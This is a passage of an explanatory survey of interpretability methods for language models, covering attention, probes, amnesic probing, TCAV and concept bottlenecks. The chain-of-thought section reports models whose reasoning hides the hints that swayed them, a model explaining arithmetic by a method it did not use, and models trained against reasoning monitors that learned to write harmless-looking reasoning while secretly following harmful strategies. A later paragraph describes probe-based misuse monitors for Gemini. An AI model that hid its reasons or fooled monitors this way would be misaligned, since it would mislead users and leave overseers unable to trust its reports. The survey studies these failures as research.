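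| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anemia records, the original weights were much more useful than the alternatives from the imitating network. This is good evidence that attention isn't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it is faithful, because the weights can pick out words that are useful for the task whether or not the LSTM relied on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They also cautioned against looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

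In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against using attention as an explanation are mistaken, and they identify a part of the attention matrix that they find has a causal role in the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more practical objection from Bastings and Filippova, who see little reason to worry about whether attention is faithful when other measures of word importance already exist. But Jain and Wallace warned against treating one of those measures, gradients, as the ground truth, and without an agreed ground truth, a low correlation between two measures can't show which one is wrong.

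### Making the classifier use only the highlighted words

Another approach was to build the explanation into the model. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) split the model into a generator, which reads the whole text and selects some words as the rationale, and a classifier, which predicts the label from those words alone. The two are trained together to make accurate predictions and keep rationales short.

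They tested this on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The score was the share of selected words that fell within passages annotators had marked as relevant. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) lists the results as 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Attention scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% when highlighting about as many words.

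Unlike a heatmap, this design guarantees that the classifier did not use the words left out, because it never received them. But the generator reads the whole text, and its choice of words is unexplained. In principle, it could learn to pick one neutral word for good beers and another for bad ones, and the classifier could infer the rating from that word. Checking the chosen words against human annotations would expose such a code, but otherwise this check measures plausibility. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two criteria closer to faithfulness. The rationale alone should lead to the same prediction (sufficiency), and the rest of the text should not be enough to predict the label (comprehensiveness).

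### Reasons learned from people

Selecting important words doesn't show how they support the answer, so some researchers trained models to write sentences instead. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues (2018) added written explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to *NILE* (2020), paid workers highlighted words that could explain the correct label, then used those words to write a short explanation.

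The workers who wrote the e-SNLI explanations were justifying the dataset's labels, with no model involved. A model trained to reproduce their sentences learns how people justify correct answers, but the training doesn't tie those sentences to the computation behind the model's own answer. For example, the model that Mu and Andreas studied used the word "nobody" as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction". If its developers had also trained it on e-SNLI, it might have explained a correct answer with "The women are preparing a meal, so somebody is cooking." Readers would accept this explanation, but it wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

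Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, shows a similar mismatch. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's computation as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When Lindsey's group asked the model how it had got the answer, it generated an explanation of the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

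### Does written reasoning mention what swayed the answer?

Newer models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model processes this text as input, so the text can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Researchers test whether the reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

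In an early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy dropped by as much as 36%, and the models' written reasoning justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

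Those figures vary by model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees just the answer would usually miss them. The rates also depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

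Models that act as agents also get information from emails, notes and web pages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. One scenario asked about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue revealing the user's political leaning appeared, with identical wording, in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. Among answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers measured the share whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. This share was lower for all 15 models when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). The rates were higher for every model when a second AI judge was used, but the main findings held.

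*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. It may be incomplete rather than false, because any short text must leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava told small models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, then sampled each model's reasoning repeatedly. For Gemma-3-4b, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor was close to 90%. When hints were hidden in metadata, extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention. The distinction between incomplete and false is sound, but a user who reads only one sample may still not see the deciding factor.

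Hints can also change how many of the written steps affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared reasoning on 100 examples with and without a hint that suggested an answer. With the hint, far fewer steps affected the answer, but a reader could not have noticed this from the number of steps, which stayed about the same. The drop occurred even in the 37 cases where the model would have given the suggested answer without the hint.

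Tests with planted hints are deliberately hard, so their results are not error rates for ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints. They asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that systematically argued for "yes" both times or "no" both times. The rate of such paired answers reached 13% for some production models, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

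Training can make a model's written reasoning more misleading. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, who included monitoring of written reasoning in the training reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while secretly following harmful strategies.

### What a highlighted word leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful word score can't show which property of the word mattered. Suppose "waste" did decide the classifier's verdict on the film. The word expresses disapproval, belongs to the stock phrase "waste of time", and may have been common in the negative reviews used for training. Deleting it removes all three properties at once, so the score can't separate their effects. But they lead to different predictions about how the classifier would treat a review of a film about nuclear waste.

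*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes that a highlight must refer to specific tokens, which limits how abstract the explanation can be. A written reason can name a property such as disapproval, but the model may not have used that property. To check, researchers had to look for the property in the model's activations, first with probes and then with concept activation vectors, which are directions that separate examples of a chosen concept from other examples.

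## Probing classifiers and the move to whole layers

Even the neurons that Dalvi and colleagues ranked lowest contained much of the information about parts of speech. One explanation is that this information is spread across the whole layer. Researchers who hold this view test whether a small classifier, called a probe, can predict a known linguistic property from all of a layer's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Other groups soon applied it to the hidden states of translation systems and to vectors that represent whole sentences.

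### Reading part of speech from a layer

The word "walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk home". To find out whether a layer of a language model separates the two uses, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They collect sentences in which annotators have marked every word's part of speech.
2. They run the sentences through the model and store the activation vector h that the layer computes for each word. The model's own weights stay fixed.
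3. They train a linear classifier on most of the stored vectors. For each tag t, such as "noun", it computes the score wₜ · h + bₜ, and it predicts the tag with the highest score.
4. They measure the classifier's accuracy on words from sentences they held back.
5. They repeat the procedure for the other layers and compare the results.

The weights wₜ define a direction, so every number in the layer can contribute to the score for "noun".

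A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a linear probe on BERT's activations sorted words into 12 coarse parts of speech with 92.34% accuracy, while always guessing the most common tag would be right 31.76% of the time. Belinkov describes two stricter baselines, one using word embeddings that ignore context and the other using the same network with random weights.

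*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) shows how much these baselines matter. Its ten probing tasks test networks that turn a sentence into one vector, and each task has 100,000 training sentences. For the tense task, no main verb in the test sentences appeared as a main verb in training, so the probe could not succeed by memorising verbs. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the tasks. The LSTM reads each sentence in both directions.

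| Task | Guessing | Average of word embeddings | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| one word replaced by an odd one? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

Training the LSTM made almost no difference to the tense score. In 95.2% of the test sentences, most verbs shared the main verb's tense, so an average of the word embeddings was enough to predict it. The untrained LSTM was also as good as the trained one at detecting odd words, which Conneau and colleagues attribute to the architecture. The evidence that training taught the network something about syntax is therefore its gain of a few points over the untrained network on tree depth and word order, not its raw accuracy.

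### The order of properties in BERT

The best-known layer-by-layer result comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They studied the 24-layer version of BERT with a series of probes for each property. The first probe received only the word embeddings, the next also received layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain at a layer is the improvement in the probe's score when that layer becomes available, and the gains give an average:

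expected layer = Σ (layer number × gain at that layer) ÷ Σ (gain at that layer)

Suppose a probe scores 80 with the embeddings alone, 90 after adding layer 1, 94 after adding layer 2 and 95 after adding layer 3. Later layers don't improve the score. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×1) ÷ 15 = 1.4.

Part of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in much the same order. A second measure, the weight that a probe learned to give each layer when it could use all of them, showed the same trend.

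The order holds only on average. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. In later layers, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues also found that the probes could classify most examples in the first few layers, probably through shortcuts. A property's average position therefore depends partly on how many of these easy examples its dataset contains.

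Later models don't all show the pattern found in BERT. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In English, probes could identify inflection (such as plural or past tense) at every layer, with accuracy of about 90% or higher. They could easily identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", in early layers, but less easily in deeper ones. For general text tasks, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that probes on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 worked best between 50 and 70% of the way through the model. Probing at a fixed depth of 60% beat the usual baseline on 21 of 24 tasks.

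### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of revealing what the layer represents. If a layer preserves the identity of every word, a powerful enough probe can memorise which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always count as an adverb, for instance, and "house" always as a determiner. Since these tags follow no rule of grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined:

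selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It could learn meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy only slightly, to 97.2%, and raised selectivity to 16.6.

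Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech. The BERT ordering also warrants caution, because Tenney and colleagues used no control tasks.

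Control tasks assume that activations cannot encode random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt to the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although another test in the same paper suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption about random tags. The tags are random, but each depends on the word, and the activations do contain information about the word. Li and Subramani's results illustrate the problem. They found that selectivity for a word's dictionary form was close to zero, which they interpret as a sign of surface correlations. But a probe that recognises the word can solve both the real task and the control, so we would expect low selectivity even if the layer represented the word perfectly.

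*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how long a message would have to be to convey the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule gets a worse score than one that reaches the same accuracy with a simple rule. Control tasks are still used, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probes. Researchers also adapt them to test for new shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would restore a correct answer when inserted into another run. A probe might have succeeded by detecting only an activation's position in the reasoning, so the control shuffled the labels among activations from the same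 position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

### Removing a property

Even a selective probe cannot show that the model uses the property it detects. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations.

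Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the property and measured the effect on the model, a method they named amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe and deleted the directions it relied on. For a direction u of length 1, the deletion is:

new h = h − (h · u)u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), removing the component of h along u leaves (0, 4), so a probe can no longer learn anything from the first number. Because other directions may carry the same information, the researchers trained a new probe on the result, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

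Before the removal, BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input. Removing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy to 61.92%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.65%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not lower accuracy (94.21%, against 94.00% before), although a probe could read that property with 85.12% accuracy. Across six properties, there was almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it affected BERT's predictions.

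When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, so that BERT had to infer them from context, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%. The drop was largest for function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.29% to 16.64%, while accuracy on nouns fell from 42.91% to 34.26%. The effects by layer also differed from the order Tenney and colleagues had found. With the words visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, not in the early layers. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, but the disagreement suggests that the layer where a property is easiest to read need not be the layer where it matters most.

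But the deletion removed 264 directions for coarse part of speech and 585 for a finer set of 45 tags, out of a vector of 768 numbers. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared it with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection deletes one direction per tag, the difference between the average activation for that tag and the average for all the others. LEACE is proven to leave no linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent after each removal.

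| Method | Coarse tags removed | Random control | Fine tags removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeated probes, Elazar and colleagues | 61.92 | 89.65 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| repeated probes, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 72.95 | 90.21 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| mean projection | 86.87 | 94.05 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| LEACE | 90.18 | 93.95 | 70.96 | 94.01 |

In the repeated experiment, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the fine tags, so the original method could not show that BERT used them. The gentler methods did show it, but with much smaller effects. For coarse tags, the loss was between 4 and 7 points, compared with 32 in the original study. BERT does seem to use part of speech, but much of the damage that Elazar and colleagues measured probably came from removing other information along with it.

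### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers used early probes on transformers to look for parts of speech and verb tense. They have since used probes to look for time, space and truth, as *What are They Thinking?* (2026) recounts. Developers also use probes to monitor models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that read a middle layer of Google's model as it processes a request and can trigger a response to misuse. These probes outperformed classifiers built from language models, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

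A probe used as a monitor only has to detect harmful requests, so it matters little whether the model itself uses the direction the probe found. But the probe can still rely on shortcuts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that such probes flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

Linear probes can also detect whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary English sentences and made faulty copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained probes to separate the two sets, then tested them on sentences that people had judged acceptable or unacceptable. The probes separated these better than the model's probabilities for them did. The English probe for Gemma-2-9B also worked in other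 languages. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable Swedish sentence, it scored the acceptable one higher 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities. When all the sentences were grammatical, the probes were worse than the probabilities at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, so they don't simply detect sentences that sound likely.

Wang and colleagues also tested how widely the information was spread. Probes worked well with only about ten activations chosen from across all the layers, and even random selections of that size carried some of the information. These results conflict with both a pure single-neuron view and the idea that a probe needs the whole layer.

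A model can still fail to use information that a probe finds in it. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who will leave, although "Mary" is closer to the verb. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that a linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the right person in all 24 sentences of this type, across three languages, while the model itself chose the right paraphrase only 58.3% of the time. The sample is small, and the probe's score is inflated because it is the best across all layers and several kinds of input. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model often had the information but did not use it.

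All of these probes could find only a property that someone had chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues produced their labels automatically, but they had already decided to look for grammaticality.

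## Concept-based explanation with chosen and discovered concepts

Concept-based explanation tries to measure how much a property of the input affected a model's output. Its supporters hold that an explanation should use the concepts people reason with, such as good food or a rude waiter, and should state how much each one changed the prediction. A probe can show that a layer separates nouns from verbs, but not how much that distinction affected a particular output. Word-importance scores measure effects on the output, but they assign them to words rather than to properties of those words.

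Concept-based methods differ in where the concepts come from. In the earliest methods, a person picks them and supplies examples. Later, some researchers built models that pass every prediction through a list of concepts, while others clustered a model's activations and asked people to name the clusters.

### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They designed it for image classifiers, whose inputs are pixel values that mean little to a person individually.

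To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, an analyst collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The concept activation vector v has length 1 and points in the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest.

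TCAV then goes beyond probing by connecting v to the network's output. Let s(h) be the score that the rest of the network computes for the class "zebra" from the layer's activations h. Moving h a small distance ε along v adds a little of the concept, and the sensitivity is the change in the score per unit of distance:

sensitivity = [s(h + εv) − s(h)] ÷ ε, as ε shrinks towards zero

The gradient of s lists how fast the score changes with each activation. For a tiny step, the total change is the sum of each activation's movement times its rate of change, so the formula becomes:

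sensitivity = (gradient of s at h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this number is positive. Suppose a layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains four photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| C | (−0.2, 0.9) | −0.12 + 0.72 = 0.6 |
| D | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 |

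Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so photograph D counts as much as photograph A, and would still do so if its sensitivity were 0.001. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 75% of the decision. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use the sizes of the sensitivities instead.

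### Testing against random concepts

Any two sets of photographs produce some vector, even if the photographs meant to show the concept are a random collection. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new set of random photographs each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ reliably from 0.5. The test eliminated the concept "dotted" for zebras in one layer of the network GoogLeNet, even though its score was high. With 500 runs, however, a small but consistent deviation from 0.5 can pass, so the test shows that an association is stable, not that it is large.

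The surviving concepts often made sense. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network on gender labels.

Kim and colleagues checked the TCAV scores against an approximate known answer by printing captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different shares of wrong captions. The more a network relied on the captions, the worse it should do on photographs without them. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people who saw heatmaps of important pixels instead correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

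TCAV also helped diagnose errors in a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a high score at grade 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. All these experiments used images, and Kim and colleagues left other kinds of data to future work.

### Edited restaurant reviews

TCAV needs only examples and activations, so it is easy to apply to language models by replacing the photographs with passages of text. Checking the results is harder, because measuring a concept's true effect on a model requires changing that concept and nothing else.

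Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* dataset for this purpose. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them, changing only one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) in each rewrite. The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each aspect of a text as positive, negative or unknown, and five people rated the whole text from one to five stars. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars, while a version with terrible lobster gets two.

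The effect of a concept on a model is then the model's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. The same subtraction on the human ratings gives the effect on readers. The table shows the average gain in stars when an aspect changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
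| noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The aspects had the same order of influence on BERT's ratings as on people's, but service and ambiance affected BERT's ratings more. This result is a concept-based explanation of the classifier, and it required only carefully edited texts, not access to the classifier's activations.

Few datasets come with such edits, so Abraham and colleagues asked whether explanation methods could predict the effects without them. Their baseline was deliberately simple. To estimate what better food would do to a review, it finds a different, genuine review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts the model's outputs for the two. Other methods in the comparison were:

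- CONEXP, which subtracts the average output for all reviews with bad food from the average for all reviews with good food;
- S-Learner, a regression that predicts the model's output from the labels of all four aspects;
- INLP, the repeated removal of probe directions that Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing;
- CausaLM, which trains a copy of the model to lose the concept;
- ConceptSHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among a set of concepts.

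The table gives their errors for the BERT classifier. Each effect is a list of changes in the probabilities of the five ratings. The direction error is 0 if the predicted and true changes point the same way and 1 if they are unrelated. The size error compares only how large the changes are.

| Method | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|
| random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| matched review (baseline) | 0.61 | 0.44 |
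| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |

No method matched the baseline on size, and only INLP matched it on direction. INLP's success depended on the model, since its direction error on GPT-2 was 1.00. TCAV did no better than random guessing on direction and worse than random guessing on size.

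The comparison is not entirely fair to TCAV. The baseline, S-Learner and CONEXP all receive the direction of the edit, such as from bad food to good, but TCAV does not. Abraham and colleagues also adapted TCAV by training each vector to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that leave it out. The vector for food therefore represents whether a review mentions food, and we would not expect it to distinguish praise from complaint. Finally, they used the raw sensitivity for each review, whereas Kim and colleagues designed the score to describe a whole class. The results are therefore good evidence against using TCAV in this form to explain a single review, but weaker evidence about its original use.

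### Correlated and missing concepts

Restaurants with good food often have good service as well, and a method can easily credit one with the effect of the other. Suppose a classifier adds 2 stars for good food and 1 star for good service. Suppose also that 80% of the reviews that praise the food praise the service, compared with 30% of those that criticise the food. Subtracting the two groups' average ratings gives an effect for food of

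2 + 1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2.5 stars

and the extra half star belongs to service. By Abraham and colleagues' account, only S-Learner and CausaLM try to control for such correlations. TCAV has the problem too, because a vector trained on reviews that mention food may partly point towards whatever else those reviews tend to mention.

Kim and colleagues noticed that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are far from perpendicular. They therefore train a vector to separate the two concepts from each other instead of separating each from random examples. This allows finer comparisons, but only between concepts that the analyst has thought to compare.

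A list chosen in advance can also leave out something the model uses. Kim and colleagues accept that no such interpretation will cover all human concepts. Researchers can, however, estimate how much a particular list misses:

completeness = (accuracy from the concept directions alone − chance) ÷ (accuracy from all activations − chance)

If accuracy is 20% from guessing, 70% from the full model and 65% from the concept directions, completeness is (65 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20) = 0.9. Abraham and colleagues found values above 0.9 for all their models with just the four restaurant concepts. TCAV and ConceptSHAP used the same directions but failed to predict the direction of the effects, so a nearly complete set of concepts doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Correlation between concepts can also inflate completeness, because when a concept is missing from the list, a related one on the list may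 carry enough of the same information to keep accuracy high.

### Models built on concepts

A developer can build a model that has to use particular concepts, rather than asking which concepts an existing model uses. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) traces this design, the concept bottleneck, to Koh and colleagues (2020). One layer of the network converts the input into scores for a set of human-understandable concepts, and the network makes its final prediction from those scores. For a restaurant review, the layer might output 0.9 for "good food" and 0.8 for "rude service". With weights of 2 and −1, these would contribute 1.8 and −0.8 to the score for a favourable verdict. A user who thinks the second score is wrong can set it to zero and see what the model predicts instead.

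The early versions required people to label concepts in the training data. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, avoided this for text with a model named ConRAT. It builds on the rationale models of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, which select some words and make a prediction from those alone. ConRAT selects several passages of fixed length, one for each concept. A second component switches off concepts that the text doesn't discuss, and a third predicts the label:

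output = softmax(α₁s₁P₁ + α₂s₂P₂ + α₃s₃P₃ + …)

Here P₁ is the list of class scores computed from the first passage, s₁ is 1 if its concept is present and 0 otherwise, and α₁ is the concept's learned weight. During training, two penalties discourage the passages from overlapping and from having similar internal representations.

Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on beer reviews with only the overall rating as a label. They had it learn ten concepts with 20-word passages, kept the five that overlapped least, and matched these by hand to the five aspects that annotators had marked: appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. The passages had an F1 score of 44.9 out of 100 against the annotations. The best rival scored 34.8, even though it was trained separately on each aspect's rating. Antognini and Faltings suspect that the rivals did badly because ratings for different aspects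 of a beer are highly correlated, so a model trained to predict the aroma rating can succeed by selecting words about taste.

ConRAT matched the 91.4% accuracy of an ordinary network that read the full reviews, but it had learned partly by imitating that network. A smaller version with five 10-word passages reached 89.6% with imitation and 86.5% without it. Accuracy also traded off against readable concepts. Removing the penalty on overlap raised the smaller version's accuracy to 91.1% but lowered its F1 from 26.9 to 18.4.

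### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) say in *Language in a Bottle* that concept bottlenecks were held back because people had to write the list of concepts and the models were often less accurate than ordinary ones. For image classification, they had GPT-3 write candidate concepts instead. Similar text classifiers soon followed. In one early design, Text Bottleneck Models, GPT-4 scored every text on every concept. This is expensive, since scoring 560,000 texts on 476 concepts would take more than 266 million queries.

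Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, found a cheaper procedure:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, scores each training text by its similarity to each concept.
3. A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
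4. A language model learns to reproduce these scores in a new layer with one neuron per concept.
5. A linear classifier, with most of its weights pushed to zero, predicts the class from the new neurons.

The table compares the resulting models' accuracy, in percent, with an ordinary classifier's. All of them started from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Concepts, no correction | Concepts with correction |
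|---|---|---|---|
| film-review sentences | 94.62 | 90.12 | 94.07 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.78 | 93.12 | 98.06 |
| news topics | 95.08 | 90.09 | 94.53 |
| DBpedia categories | 99.17 | 98.31 | 99.28 |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by about 1 to 5 percentage points without correction, but the loss almost disappears with it. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing inaccurate concept scores. But the correction uses the class label, which suggests a less favourable explanation. If a customer praises the flavours in an otherwise negative review, the correction sets the training target for "amazing flavors" to zero. The neuron then learns to respond to favourable reviews as well as to praise for flavour, which improves accuracy but means its name describes it less well.

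In a case study, Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, and the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%, clearly described something as overpriced. This suggests that the neuron mostly matches its name, but about a fifth of the changed predictions have some other cause, unless the judging model was wrong about them. Human raters also scored how well neurons' names fit the texts that activated them most. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for an imitation of earlier text bottlenecks.

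Generating text is harder than classifying it, because no practical list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a group of unnamed neurons beside the concept neurons. The final layer could then rely only on the unnamed neurons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed neurons, while training those neurons to make the classifier fail.

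They applied this design to Llama 3 8B, using each dataset's class labels as concepts. When they set the neuron for one of 14 DBpedia categories to a high value, the generated text belonged to that category 76% of the time. Without the training against the classifier, it did so 21% of the time.

The method can raise the perplexity of the generated text, which is lower when another language model finds the text more predictable. Perplexity rose from 6.62 to 13.03 for Yelp reviews and from 12.52 to 18.25 for news, but fell from 41.50 to 37.59 for DBpedia. Sun and colleagues consider such differences too small to matter, because incoherent text can reach a perplexity of about 500. A more serious limitation is that the concepts explain little. The news model has only four named concepts, "world", "sport", "business" and "technology", so the unnamed neurons have to supply nearly everything else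 about a sentence.

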